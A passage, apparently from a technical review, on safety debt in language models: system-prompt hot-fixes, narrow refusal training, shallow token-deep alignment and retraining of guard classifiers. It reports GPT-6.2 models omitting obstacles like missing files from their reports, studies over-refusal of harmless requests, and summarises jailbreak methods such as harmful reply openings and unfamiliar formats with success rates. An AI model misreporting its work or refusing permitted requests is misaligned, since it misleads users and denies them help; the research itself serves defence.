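If d′ stays at 2.4 and the criterion moves from 0.553 to 0.302, the model refuses 82 percent of harmful requests instead of 74, but also 7 percent of harmless ones instead of 4. A prompt rule can have roughly the same effect as lowering a classifier's threshold, with a similar increase in refusals of harmless requests.

The result is more reliable for the ten open-weight models, which answered 850 requests under each prompt, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered samples of 28 to 30. The method also counts offering a safe alternative to a harmful request as a failure to refuse, so it may undervalue some good prompts.

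### Debt that developers admit

Programmers often leave comments in their code admitting that something needs fixing later, which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) looked for such comments in 93,142 Python files that use language models, collected from public code repositories in January 2024. After discarding duplicates, licence notices and the like, they had 340,840 comments, of which 6,042 admitted some kind of debt.

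Two researchers then classified a sample of 998 comments by hand. Of these, 66 (6.6 percent) were about prompts, such as reminders to refine a template or deal with a prompt that had grown too long. This was the largest category specific to language models, ahead of settings such as the randomness of the output (45) and the software frameworks that connect models to applications (43). But more than 800 comments fell outside every category specific to language models. If the sample is typical, the whole collection contains about 400 comments admitting prompt debt, or one comment in every 850.

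That count covers only what developers noticed and wrote down. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* argues that most prompt debt goes unnoticed. A team that has never specified what a prompt should do cannot tell when an edit breaks it, and a proper test costs money every time because it calls the model, whereas trying a new wording by hand is almost free. The argument is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed or refuted from comments. A note to improve a prompt also doesn't prove that the prompt ever failed, and the count would miss prompts that a company keeps outside its code.

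Aljohani and Do conclude that prompts made of explicit instructions are especially prone to debt, because such prompts made up 38.6 percent of those they classified. That share does not support the conclusion without a figure for how common these prompts are in general, since they could be the most popular kind.

### The life of a hot-fix

A hot-fix is a quick correction to a system already in use. Anthropic's published prompts contain many, and some have lasted only one model. The prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet told the model to number the letters of a word before counting them, because language models were notoriously bad at counting letters. When Claude 4 came out in May 2025, the instruction was gone and the new model could count correctly without it. The Claude 4 prompt added a rule against opening a reply by praising the question. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update about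 a month earlier, probably too late for Anthropic to train its new model not to flatter users.

Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, documented the cycle a year later. Opus 4.6 needed a note saying who the US president was, because its training data led it to cast doubt on the result of the 2024 election. Opus 4.7's more recent training data supplied the missing knowledge, so Anthropic removed the note entirely.

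Anthropic also dropped a rule against describing actions between asterisks and a ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumes that Opus 4.7 no longer had these habits. However, the word ban is in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which Willison (2026) examined in September in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. Fable and Opus are different lines of models, so the ban may have been unnecessary for Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's training was evidently still producing the habit five months later.

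Anthropic also adds new rules as it removes old ones. The prompt for Opus 4.7 gained instructions on eating disorders and on demands for one-word answers to contested questions. The prompt for Fable 5.1 gained a long section against reproducing song lyrics, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Unlike the rule about counting letters, the lyrics rule expresses a company policy, so a more capable model would not make it redundant. A better model might even remember more lyrics. Prompts can therefore keep growing even if Anthropic eventually removes every hot-fix for a weakness.

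A rule that disappears from the published prompt may also have moved elsewhere. The Fable 5 prompt explained when the model could end an abusive conversation, but the Fable 5.1 prompt does not mention this. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules and attributed them to a separate block of instructions, which Anthropic does not publish.

### Cutting Claude Code's prompt

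The largest known cut to a system prompt was in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In February 2026 its system prompt was 1,490 lines long. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) divided it into 56 blocks and identified 21 places where blocks interfered with each other. Four were direct contradictions. For example, a general section required the model to always use its to-do list tool, but the instructions for saving and submitting code prohibited using it. In another 13 places, the prompt stated the same rule two or three times in slightly different words, so editing one copy could easily create a new conflict.

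Mason thinks separate teams added their parts of the prompt without testing them together. A simple program could have found 20 of the 21 problems. But Mason was the only person who labelled them, and did so by reading the prompt without running the model, so it is unclear how often any of them led to a mistake.

In July, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) announced that the company had removed over 80 percent of this prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Transcripts of the company's own use had shown that a single request could tell the model both to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments, because the system prompt, the user's message and optional instruction files called skills all contained instructions on the subject. Claude usually worked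 out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so.

One of the old rules was to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some complicated code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new rule is to write code that reads like the code around it, including how heavily it is commented.

This is good evidence against the prediction that layers become hard to remove, at least for prompt rules when a better model is available. But the cut probably removed less guidance than its size suggests, because Anthropic moved the instructions on code review and verification into skills, which the model loads when needed, and put instructions for tools into the tools' descriptions.

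The evaluations also measured coding, not safety. Anthropic had written some of the early rules to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting a user's files, and removing such a rule could barely change an average score. Suppose that without the rule, the model deletes something important in one of every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would have less than a 10 percent chance of catching a case. Anthropic advises developers to keep tight constraints in "highly important areas", but it gives no results from safety tests of the shorter prompt.

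### Rules that caused or covered a fault

Sometimes the system prompt itself causes the failure. In May 2025, an unreviewed change to the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring review of changes, according to *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*.

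That July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. In an apology, xAI blamed an update to code outside the model, which had put obsolete code back into use for about 16 hours. It also identified particular instructions as harmful, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Deleting lines like these can remove a failure, but if a few sentences can change a model's behavior this much, the model is likely to be just as sensitive to the next sentences added to its prompt.

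A prompt rule can also hide a fault that remains in the weights. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that, in two tests, these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Earlier behavioural patches in Codex included one meant to stop a model from bringing up goblins. The new patch matters more, because a user who isn't told about a missing file may trust work that the model could not finish. The patch is worth having, but someone who runs the same model outside Codex without those instructions would presumably still get the omissions.

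Mason describes a less certain case in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. When a conversation grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary in a fixed format, which has no field for preferences the user asked the agent to save. Google fixed a bug that made the summarising process loop endlessly, but did not add the field. Mason calls this treating the symptom and leaving the cause. The loop and the lost preferences could equally be two separate faults, in which case fixing one first would be reasonable.

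### Principles and firm rules

In October 2026 OpenAI applied similar thinking to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains the revision, which organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement for situations that instructions don't cover. It kept firm limits that neither users nor developers can override.

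There is a good case for keeping some rules firm. A developer can test "never approve more than the labelled dose" by comparing each reply with the label, whereas people may disagree about whether a reply showed enough care for the customer. A persistent user can also argue against applying a principle in the usual way by describing special circumstances in which the usual answer would be unkind. The 15-point gain that McCauley and colleagues measured came from explicitly telling models to ignore attempts to override a rule, which suggests that leaving no room for such arguments helps.

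Firm rules work best where the harm is serious and easy to recognise, and where there are few enough rules that someone can check each pair for conflicts. They work badly in cases their writers did not foresee. The pharmacy could keep its dosing rule and add the reason, which is that exceeding the daily total is dangerous. A capable model might then also apply the rule to the question about intervals.

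## Why refusal training can stay narrow

Unlike a prompt rule, trained refusals do not disappear when someone shortens the prompt. Developers also hope that the model learns something general about harm, and to some extent it does. But the model learns from examples, and a set of examples usually fits several rules, some much narrower than the one the developers intended.

### From examples to refusals

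In the simplest form of refusal training, developers collect harmful requests and pair each one with a written refusal. They add ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything, then train it to reproduce all the replies. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, took 1,000 harmful requests from a public collection, had GPT-4o write the refusals, and added 20,000 ordinary pairs. Two of their three models then refused more than 90 percent of harmful test requests, and the smallest refused more than 75 percent. The models also refused over 20 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program.

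Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing the target replies. For a request x and a target reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after the request and the earlier tokens. The loss falls as these probabilities rise. It has no term for harm or for the reason a request deserves a refusal, so the model can lower it by using any feature of the requests that helps to predict a refusal.

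Developers can also decide how much each kind of example counts. They multiply the loss on refusals by a number α between 0 and 1, and the loss on ordinary answers by 1 − α. A larger α makes the model more resistant to jailbreaks but usually less helpful.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model can learn from replies nobody wrote by hand, but still only for requests that developers thought to include.

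### A cue that stops predicting harm

Suppose the AI company behind the pharmacy's assistant trains it on 1,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless questions about medicines. The people who wrote the harmful questions made the harm obvious, so 900 of those questions use blunt words about death or poisoning, compared with only 200 of the harmless ones. A model that refused every bluntly worded question would do well on this data, but customers do not write like the people who built the dataset. The numbers below are invented.

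| | Harmful questions (blunt) | Harmless questions (blunt) | Miss rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In training | 1,000 (900) | 20,000 (200) | 10% | 1% |
| After release | 100 (30) | 1,000 (100) | 70% | 10% |

When a toddler has opened a packet of tablets and a frightened parent asks how many could kill a child, the assistant refuses. Yet it answers someone who means harm but asks in the calm language of a textbook. Wrongful refusals and harmful answers have both become more common. Adding more examples of blunt requests to the training data would not help, because the model already refuses those. A classifier trained on similar data could also learn to rely on blunt wording.

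Real models show the same pattern. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that asked more plainly.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly harmless wording can become a cue for refusal. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from harmful training requests while keeping the rest of the wording. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6 percent of the resulting harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 71.4 percent when ordinary examples were mixed into the training. The figure fell to 45.4 percent for loose paraphrases,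 so false refusals were more common when the wording was closer to the training data.

The choice of harmless examples seems to matter more than their number. When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless requests that shared the wording of the harmful ones, refusals of school maths problems fell from 95.8 to 1.0 percent. On a set of harmless requests chosen to sound harmful, refusals fell from 99.9 to 59.2 percent. The model also complied with more harmful requests, with the rate on one test rising from 1.4 to 8.0 percent. A model that refuses nearly every maths problem has had unusually heavy-handed training, so a commercial model would probably gain less.

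Lu and colleagues explain why refusals of harmful requests and of harmless ones that sound harmful tend to rise together. Training on one request changes the model's reply to another roughly in proportion to K, a measure of how much the two requests push the weights in the same direction. K between the two groups was high throughout training. The researchers therefore added a stage before safety training that pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart. False refusals fell, and the model kept the benefits of the safety training.

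*DDOR* (2026) proposes a way to fix false refusals without changing the model. It finds the fragment of wording that triggered the refusal and has a second model replace it with milder wording that means the same. This may be useful to a company that rents its model. But it is a correction cascade, because the rewriting step compensates for the refusal training, and someone has to recheck it whenever the refusals change.

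### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, but some requests bring these aims into conflict, so refusing would go against habits that other parts of the training rewarded. A larger model would have the same conflict, because it comes from what the training rewards. Even during safety training, OpenAI also trained its early instruction-following models to stay close to the original model and to predict ordinary text.

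The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its capabilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand kinds of input that it never learned to refuse. Greater capability can widen this gap. GPT-4 could follow one unusual kind of input that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but with fewer safeguards than it applied to ordinary requests.

Wei and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to design jailbreaks for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The jailbreaks succeeded on more than 96 percent of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 from the companies' own safety testing. Both companies had already updated their models to resist earlier jailbreaks. The models are now more than three years old, so the success rates are of historical interest, but the explanations do not depend on those rates.

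Safety training can also carry over well to new requests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, describes training two older models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Attack success fell by an average of 27.9 percent on HarmBench and 26.1 percent on a new set that the models were very unlikely to have seen before. The newest models were still far more robust than these retrained ones. The survey attributes this mainly to better data, several stages of safety training and more testing by simulated attackers. It attributes the remaining failures partly to attacks that the safety training did not cover, a problem much like mismatched generalisation.

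### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusal training can also affect too little of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base models, which had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and measured how much the two versions disagreed about each successive token of that answer. At position k, the disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

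Dₖ = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)],

where P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give to token v after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer.

Suppose the base model opens with a refusal 10 percent of the time and the safety-trained model does so 96 percent of the time. If we treat every other opening as a single alternative, D₁ is 0.96 × log(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 × log(0.04/0.90), or about 2.05 with natural logarithms. If the two models give every token the same probability later in the answer, the divergence there is zero. The measured divergence was similarly high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

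In a second experiment, the researchers tested base models, which had no safety training. The Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, and the Gemma model to 85.4 percent. When the researchers began each reply with a short apology and refusal, the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. The models had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than an opening phrase.

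Neither stage of training discourages this shortcut. People who write example replies do not begin a harmful answer and then change their minds halfway. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the replies that the model actually writes, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, almost none of these begin harmfully. The probability of a harmful answer h, with first token h₁, is

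π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can bring this product close to zero through the first factor alone and leave the second as it was.

Qi and colleagues also tried to reduce the second factor. They further trained Llama 2 on 256 examples, each consisting of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal followed the request directly half of the time, and otherwise followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on its own earlier replies to ordinary requests. The next table gives the percentage of cases in which the model produced harmful content after a harmful start to the reply.

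| Harmful tokens already in the reply | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| After the deeper training | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The success rates of two other kinds of attack also fell, from 65.6 to 19.0 percent and from 84.3 to 1.0 percent. General quality dropped slightly. Judges preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.5 percent for the retrained model. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the refusals.

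### What further rounds of training do

Developers rarely stop after one round of fine-tuning, and a later round can weaken what an earlier one taught. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In all six possible orders, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than at the start. The order made a large difference. Llama's rate of harmful compliance after the science round was 10.4 percent when that round came first and averaged 47.7 percent when it came last.

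The researchers then mixed the same 500 safety examples into each round: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. A second method penalised the model for moving away from the original model's token scores on the same examples, instead of training it on the written replies. The results are averages over three of the orders. The researchers measured false refusals on harmless requests chosen to sound harmful.

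| | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: false refusals | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: false refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the three rounds | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With written safety examples | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both methods | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

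Repeating the refusals kept the models safe but left Mistral refusing two-thirds of these harmless requests. Matching the original model mostly preserved its behavior, including Mistral's willingness to help with harmful requests and Llama's reluctance to help with harmless ones.

In the same data, most of the change in Mistral seems to be a greater readiness to refuse, as it was with prompt rules, rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Its refusal rate on 60 harmful prompts from the same family of tests rose from 72 to 99 percent. With the formulas that Gupta and Tanwisuth applied to system prompts, discriminability (d′) rises only from about 1.7 to 1.9, while the criterion (c) falls from 0.3 to −1.4. These estimates are rough because they rely on so few harmful prompts.

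A developer who checked only the three tasks would have missed all of this. For example, Mistral's average score for writing code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method. Changing the mix of safety examples gives developers some control over false refusals. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in two of the orders, Mistral's false refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, but its harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points.

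Two rounds of refusal training can also interfere with each other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) taught models to decline harmful requests and questions they could not answer. Teaching them to decline harmful requests first substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers. The reverse order produced both kinds of refusal without this loss. The result fits the first prediction from technical debt, that changing one safeguard alters what others do, and here both safeguards are in the same weights.

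### Reasoning from a policy and judging the answer

One way to weaken a false cue, such as a request's wording, is to train the model to ignore it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a disguised version and trains the model to give both the same refusal. But the 100 test requests came in the same format as the 100 training requests, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of disguise.

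Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI used for o1 and o3, tries to teach a model the reasons for refusing. Developers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant written policy, and it writes out its reasoning and a reply. Another model filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from each example and train a model on the request, the reasoning and the reply, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy. They often follow this with reinforcement learning.

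A written policy can cover requests that were not in the training data, if the model connects the request with the policy. In the fireworks example, the published extract of o3's reasoning shows that it treated the first request as a technical calculation. On the second request, it reasoned that the weapons policy applied, and refused. Its response still depended on the wording, even though it had been trained on policies.

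Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found a related limit when they used larger reasoning models to teach smaller ones. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe replies. These unsafe replies were closer than the safe ones to what the student's original model would have written. For many of the requests a student failed, more than half of eight further attempts were safe.

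Attack success fell by 28 to 35 percent on three tests when the method selected whichever of the eight replies was least like the original model's, and the method still helped after reinforcement learning. However, it lowered scores on two tests of general ability by 7.6 and 11.4 percent. The students had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from other models' reasoning, so larger models trained on their own reasoning may retain less of the old behaviour. Still, the study suggests that a model can learn to reason about a policy while much of its earlier behaviour stays in the weights.

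OpenAI changed what it rewards when it trained GPT-5. Under its earlier approach, the model learned to decide whether to comply or refuse, largely from the intent that a request implied. Safe-completion training keeps the policy reasoning but scores the answer. One score, s, measures how well the answer keeps to the policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

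r = h × s.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant about an unsafe dose. With invented numbers, a full answer might score 0.9 × 0 = 0 and a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An answer that gives the limit on the label, explains the danger of exceeding it and suggests asking a pharmacist might score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The model scores highest by being as helpful as the policy allows, however the customer words the question. It still refuses when a user states a harmful purpose, so the request does matter in the clearest cases.

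Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and by 10 points on malicious ones. On prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's.

These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so OpenAI also trained two smaller models that differed only in that respect. The one trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On biology prompts, it was more helpful but no safer overall. Human reviewers, who did not have OpenAI's policy, found it more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other model more helpful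 in 30 percent.

This is good evidence that the method reduces unnecessary refusals without making a model less safe in normal use. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the prompts were sampled from ChatGPT traffic and were not a set of jailbreaks. The method also depends on a policy and a reward model that can identify harmful answers, and harmful technical details are harder to identify than an open threat.

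### Refusals that persist later in a reply

Researchers have found other ways to extend safety beyond the opening tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides training into stages and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations can indicate harm more clearly as a harmful reply continues. This signal is hard to read from the reply itself but becomes clear when the system inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A defence can then use the signal to restore the refusal.

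A refusal that holds up against one kind of attack may fail against another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used four models to compare ordinary refusal training with the deeper training of Qi and colleagues. The attack success rates from two of its tests are shown here. The first checks whether the model's safety depends on its reply opening with a refusal, and the second checks whether refusals learned on ordinary prose carry over to an unfamiliar format.

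| | Harmful opening: ordinary | Harmful opening: deeper | Unfamiliar format: ordinary | Unfamiliar format: deeper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 82.7% | 3.0% | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 0.6% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 10.0% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 73.9% |

The deeper training almost eliminated the failure it targeted in all four models. On the unfamiliar format, it improved one model somewhat, did not change another and made Mistral worse.

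Researchers often find that a model's refusals depend heavily on one or a few directions in its activations. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that training on more varied refusal openings spreads refusal over more directions. To reduce the reliance on a few directions, Xie and colleagues randomly suppress the internal signal for refusal during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Attack success with the unfamiliar format fell to 0.2 percent or less on both Llama models and Gemma but remained at 73.5 percent on Mistral.

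The amount of suppression also affected false refusals. Llama 3 refused 20.0 percent of harmless test requests with no suppression, 28.5 percent when the signal was suppressed half of the time, and 49.5 percent with constant suppression. The researchers chose the middle setting, which was better on both measures than ordinary refusal training on the same data, where the false refusal rate was 39.5 percent. But Llama 3's conversation quality score fell from 6.89 before any of this training to 5.94, lower than the 6.27 after ordinary refusal training.

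## How safety classifiers are extended, retrained and replaced

Developers can retrain a safety classifier without changing the assistant's weights, which avoids the side effects of further refusal training. But the classifier, which many researchers call a guard, is also a learned model, and an update can damage it in much the same way. Whether it does depends a good deal on what goes into the update and what engineers check afterwards.

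### From text to a score

Most guards are language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples. Sangfor's guard begins its answer with a one-word verdict, harmful or benign, and the probability it gives that word serves as its confidence. A guard that checks a reply while the assistant is still writing needs a score at every token. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one that Anthropic built. After each token, an extra component at the end of the network turns the guard's activations into a single number z, and

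p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

converts z into an estimated probability that the complete reply will be harmful. A z of 0 gives 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and −2 gives 12 percent. The system stops the reply as soon as p passes a threshold.

A linear probe uses the same formula, but its inputs are activations that the assistant already computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get z. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that probing every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

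A single odd word can produce a high score z in a harmless reply, so z is averaged over 16 tokens during training. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 6, the average is about −3.4, which gives a probability of 3 percent. The token that scores 6 would give 99.8 percent by itself.

Another difficulty is that the training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful reply and a harmless one may open with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for that shared opening towards 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss in proportion to e raised to the averaged z. Tokens that the probe already scores as harmless then contribute very little to the loss, so the probe can give an innocent opening a low score and raise it when the harm appears.

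### Thresholds when harm is rare

Like Karne, developers usually set a threshold at the score that flags a fixed share of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues chose 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues had to set two thresholds, one for the guard on prompts and one for the guard on replies. They tried many combinations and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while false refusals stayed within limits on three tests. One of those limits was 5 percent on single questions from WildChat.

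Lowering the threshold causes more false refusals because some harmless requests always score higher than some harmful ones. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. For the next table, suppose also that each group's scores follow a bell curve and that the guard misses 10 percent of harmful requests when its false refusal rate is 1 percent.

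| False refusal rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Harmless refusals per harmful request caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 98 | 49,995 | 510 |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 14 |

At a false refusal rate of 1 percent, a guard refuses 9,999 harmless requests, so even if it caught all 100 harmful ones, fewer than one in a hundred of the refused requests would be harmful. If the threshold is lowered until the rate reaches 5 percent, the guard catches eight more harmful requests but refuses about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each additional harmful request caught.

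Wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless requests is probably too much for a guard that refuses requests outright instead of passing them on for a closer look. Moving the threshold can't reduce both false alarms and missed harmful requests at once. To reduce both, developers have to retrain or redesign the guard so that it better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Learning from a handful of jailbreaks

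Attackers had publicly broken many new defences within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how well a guard could recover after being broken, rather than trying to find one that never fails. The defence learned from as little as one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 variations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers trained an existing guard, Llama Guard 2, on these variations and harmless prompts, then reset its threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged.

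The success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attempts with the same strategies and more than 15-fold on altered versions of them. Much of this drop came from training on the variations. Without them, about 12 percent of attempts still succeeded across both tests, compared with 1.3 percent when the guard trained on all 1,000. The study also tried filters that match patterns in the text. These are a clear case of deferral, because they did well against the original strategies but lost far more of their effect on the altered ones.

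The harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge is part of why false refusals barely rose. They also point out that a quick response is of limited use if a single harmful answer can do serious damage, because someone has to notice the first successful attacks before anyone can respond.

### Sangfor's update cycle

Sangfor now runs a similar process on a guard that its customers use. Ming and colleagues followed this 1.7-billion-parameter guard through six rounds of updates, starting from the version released on 30 March 2026. Three rounds dealt with jailbreaks that put familiar requests into an unfamiliar form. The other three dealt with harmful requests on subjects the guard had never trained on, such as gambling.

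A round begins when staff confirm a failure and supply a description with at least 30 examples. Software agents then write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak, they write both harmful and harmless requests in the unfamiliar form, so that the guard cannot treat the form as a sign of harm. For a new subject, they keep all the harmless examples on that subject too, such as pairing requests for gambling help with material that discourages gambling. This helps keep the guard from relying on the kind of false cues that can make trained refusals narrow.

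Another agent checks the labels and runs the current guard eight times on each example. It keeps every difficult example, one that the guard gets wrong at least once or answers with an average confidence of 80 percent or less. It keeps only some of the easy examples, with a larger share from whichever label the guard already handles better. The difficult examples mostly carry the other label, so without this balancing the guard would learn to choose that label too often. In two rounds that Ming and colleagues examined, training on the difficult examples alone lowered the guard's F1 score by about nine points. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

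The system then trains a new guard from the original base model rather than from the previous guard, using the data kept from every round so far. Engineers can therefore discard a bad version completely. The new guard goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the agents write new data. If it scores between 90 and 95, or has lost more than 5 points on an earlier threat, it gets a further stage of reinforcement learning, which two of the six rounds needed. After two failures on the same threat, staff take over.

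A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra stage, and needs about two hours of staff time. The same work by hand took 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception involved a language that the models writing the training data handled poorly.

These updates could reduce both missed harmful requests and false alarms, which changing the threshold cannot do. The original guard caught 43 percent of harmful requests about gambling and wrongly flagged 18 percent of harmless ones. The version trained on that subject caught 99 percent and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent. On one of the new jailbreaks, the original guard already caught 97 percent of harmful requests, but only because it flagged nearly everything in that form, including 67 percent of harmless requests. The update cut the share of harmless requests flagged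 to 1.7 percent.

Ming and colleagues also checked general competence on six public tests of safety screening in Chinese and English. Between the original guard and the sixth update, F1 rose by 0.1 to 3.0 points on five of the tests and fell by 0.2 on the other. It rose from 79.7 to 82.7 on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound harmful. In the fourth round, the score on one test temporarily dropped by 4 points. All these tests contain many harmful requests, so the scores don't measure how often the guard refuses ordinary customers, almost all of whom are harmless.

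The guard still performed well on earlier threats after the last round, scoring at least 96 on all six. But training on one threat helped only a little with the next. The first five rounds raised its score on the sixth threat from 58.0 to 68.7, and the round devoted to that threat raised it to 97.0. Sangfor can therefore improve the guard quickly on a new threat, but only after identifying that threat.

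### When an update makes a guard refuse too much

In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much worse side effects. They trained Llama Guard 3 on a small set of jailbreaks and matching harmless requests, then tested it on two collections of harmless requests that other researchers had written to resemble harmful ones. They used LoRA, which adds a small number of weights to the model and trains only those. In one version of the experiment, they trained the guard on the type of jailbreak they later tested it on. In the other, they trained it on several types and tested it on one left out of training.

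| Llama Guard 3 | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmful requests blocked, XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the update | 18.7% | 2.8% | 82.0% |
| Trained on the type it would face | 30.4% | 4.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on several other types | 85.1% | 23.0% | 97.6% |

Jailbreaks of the type held back from training succeeded against the last version only 0.2 percent of the time on average, so a team that tested only its resistance to jailbreaks might well have released it.

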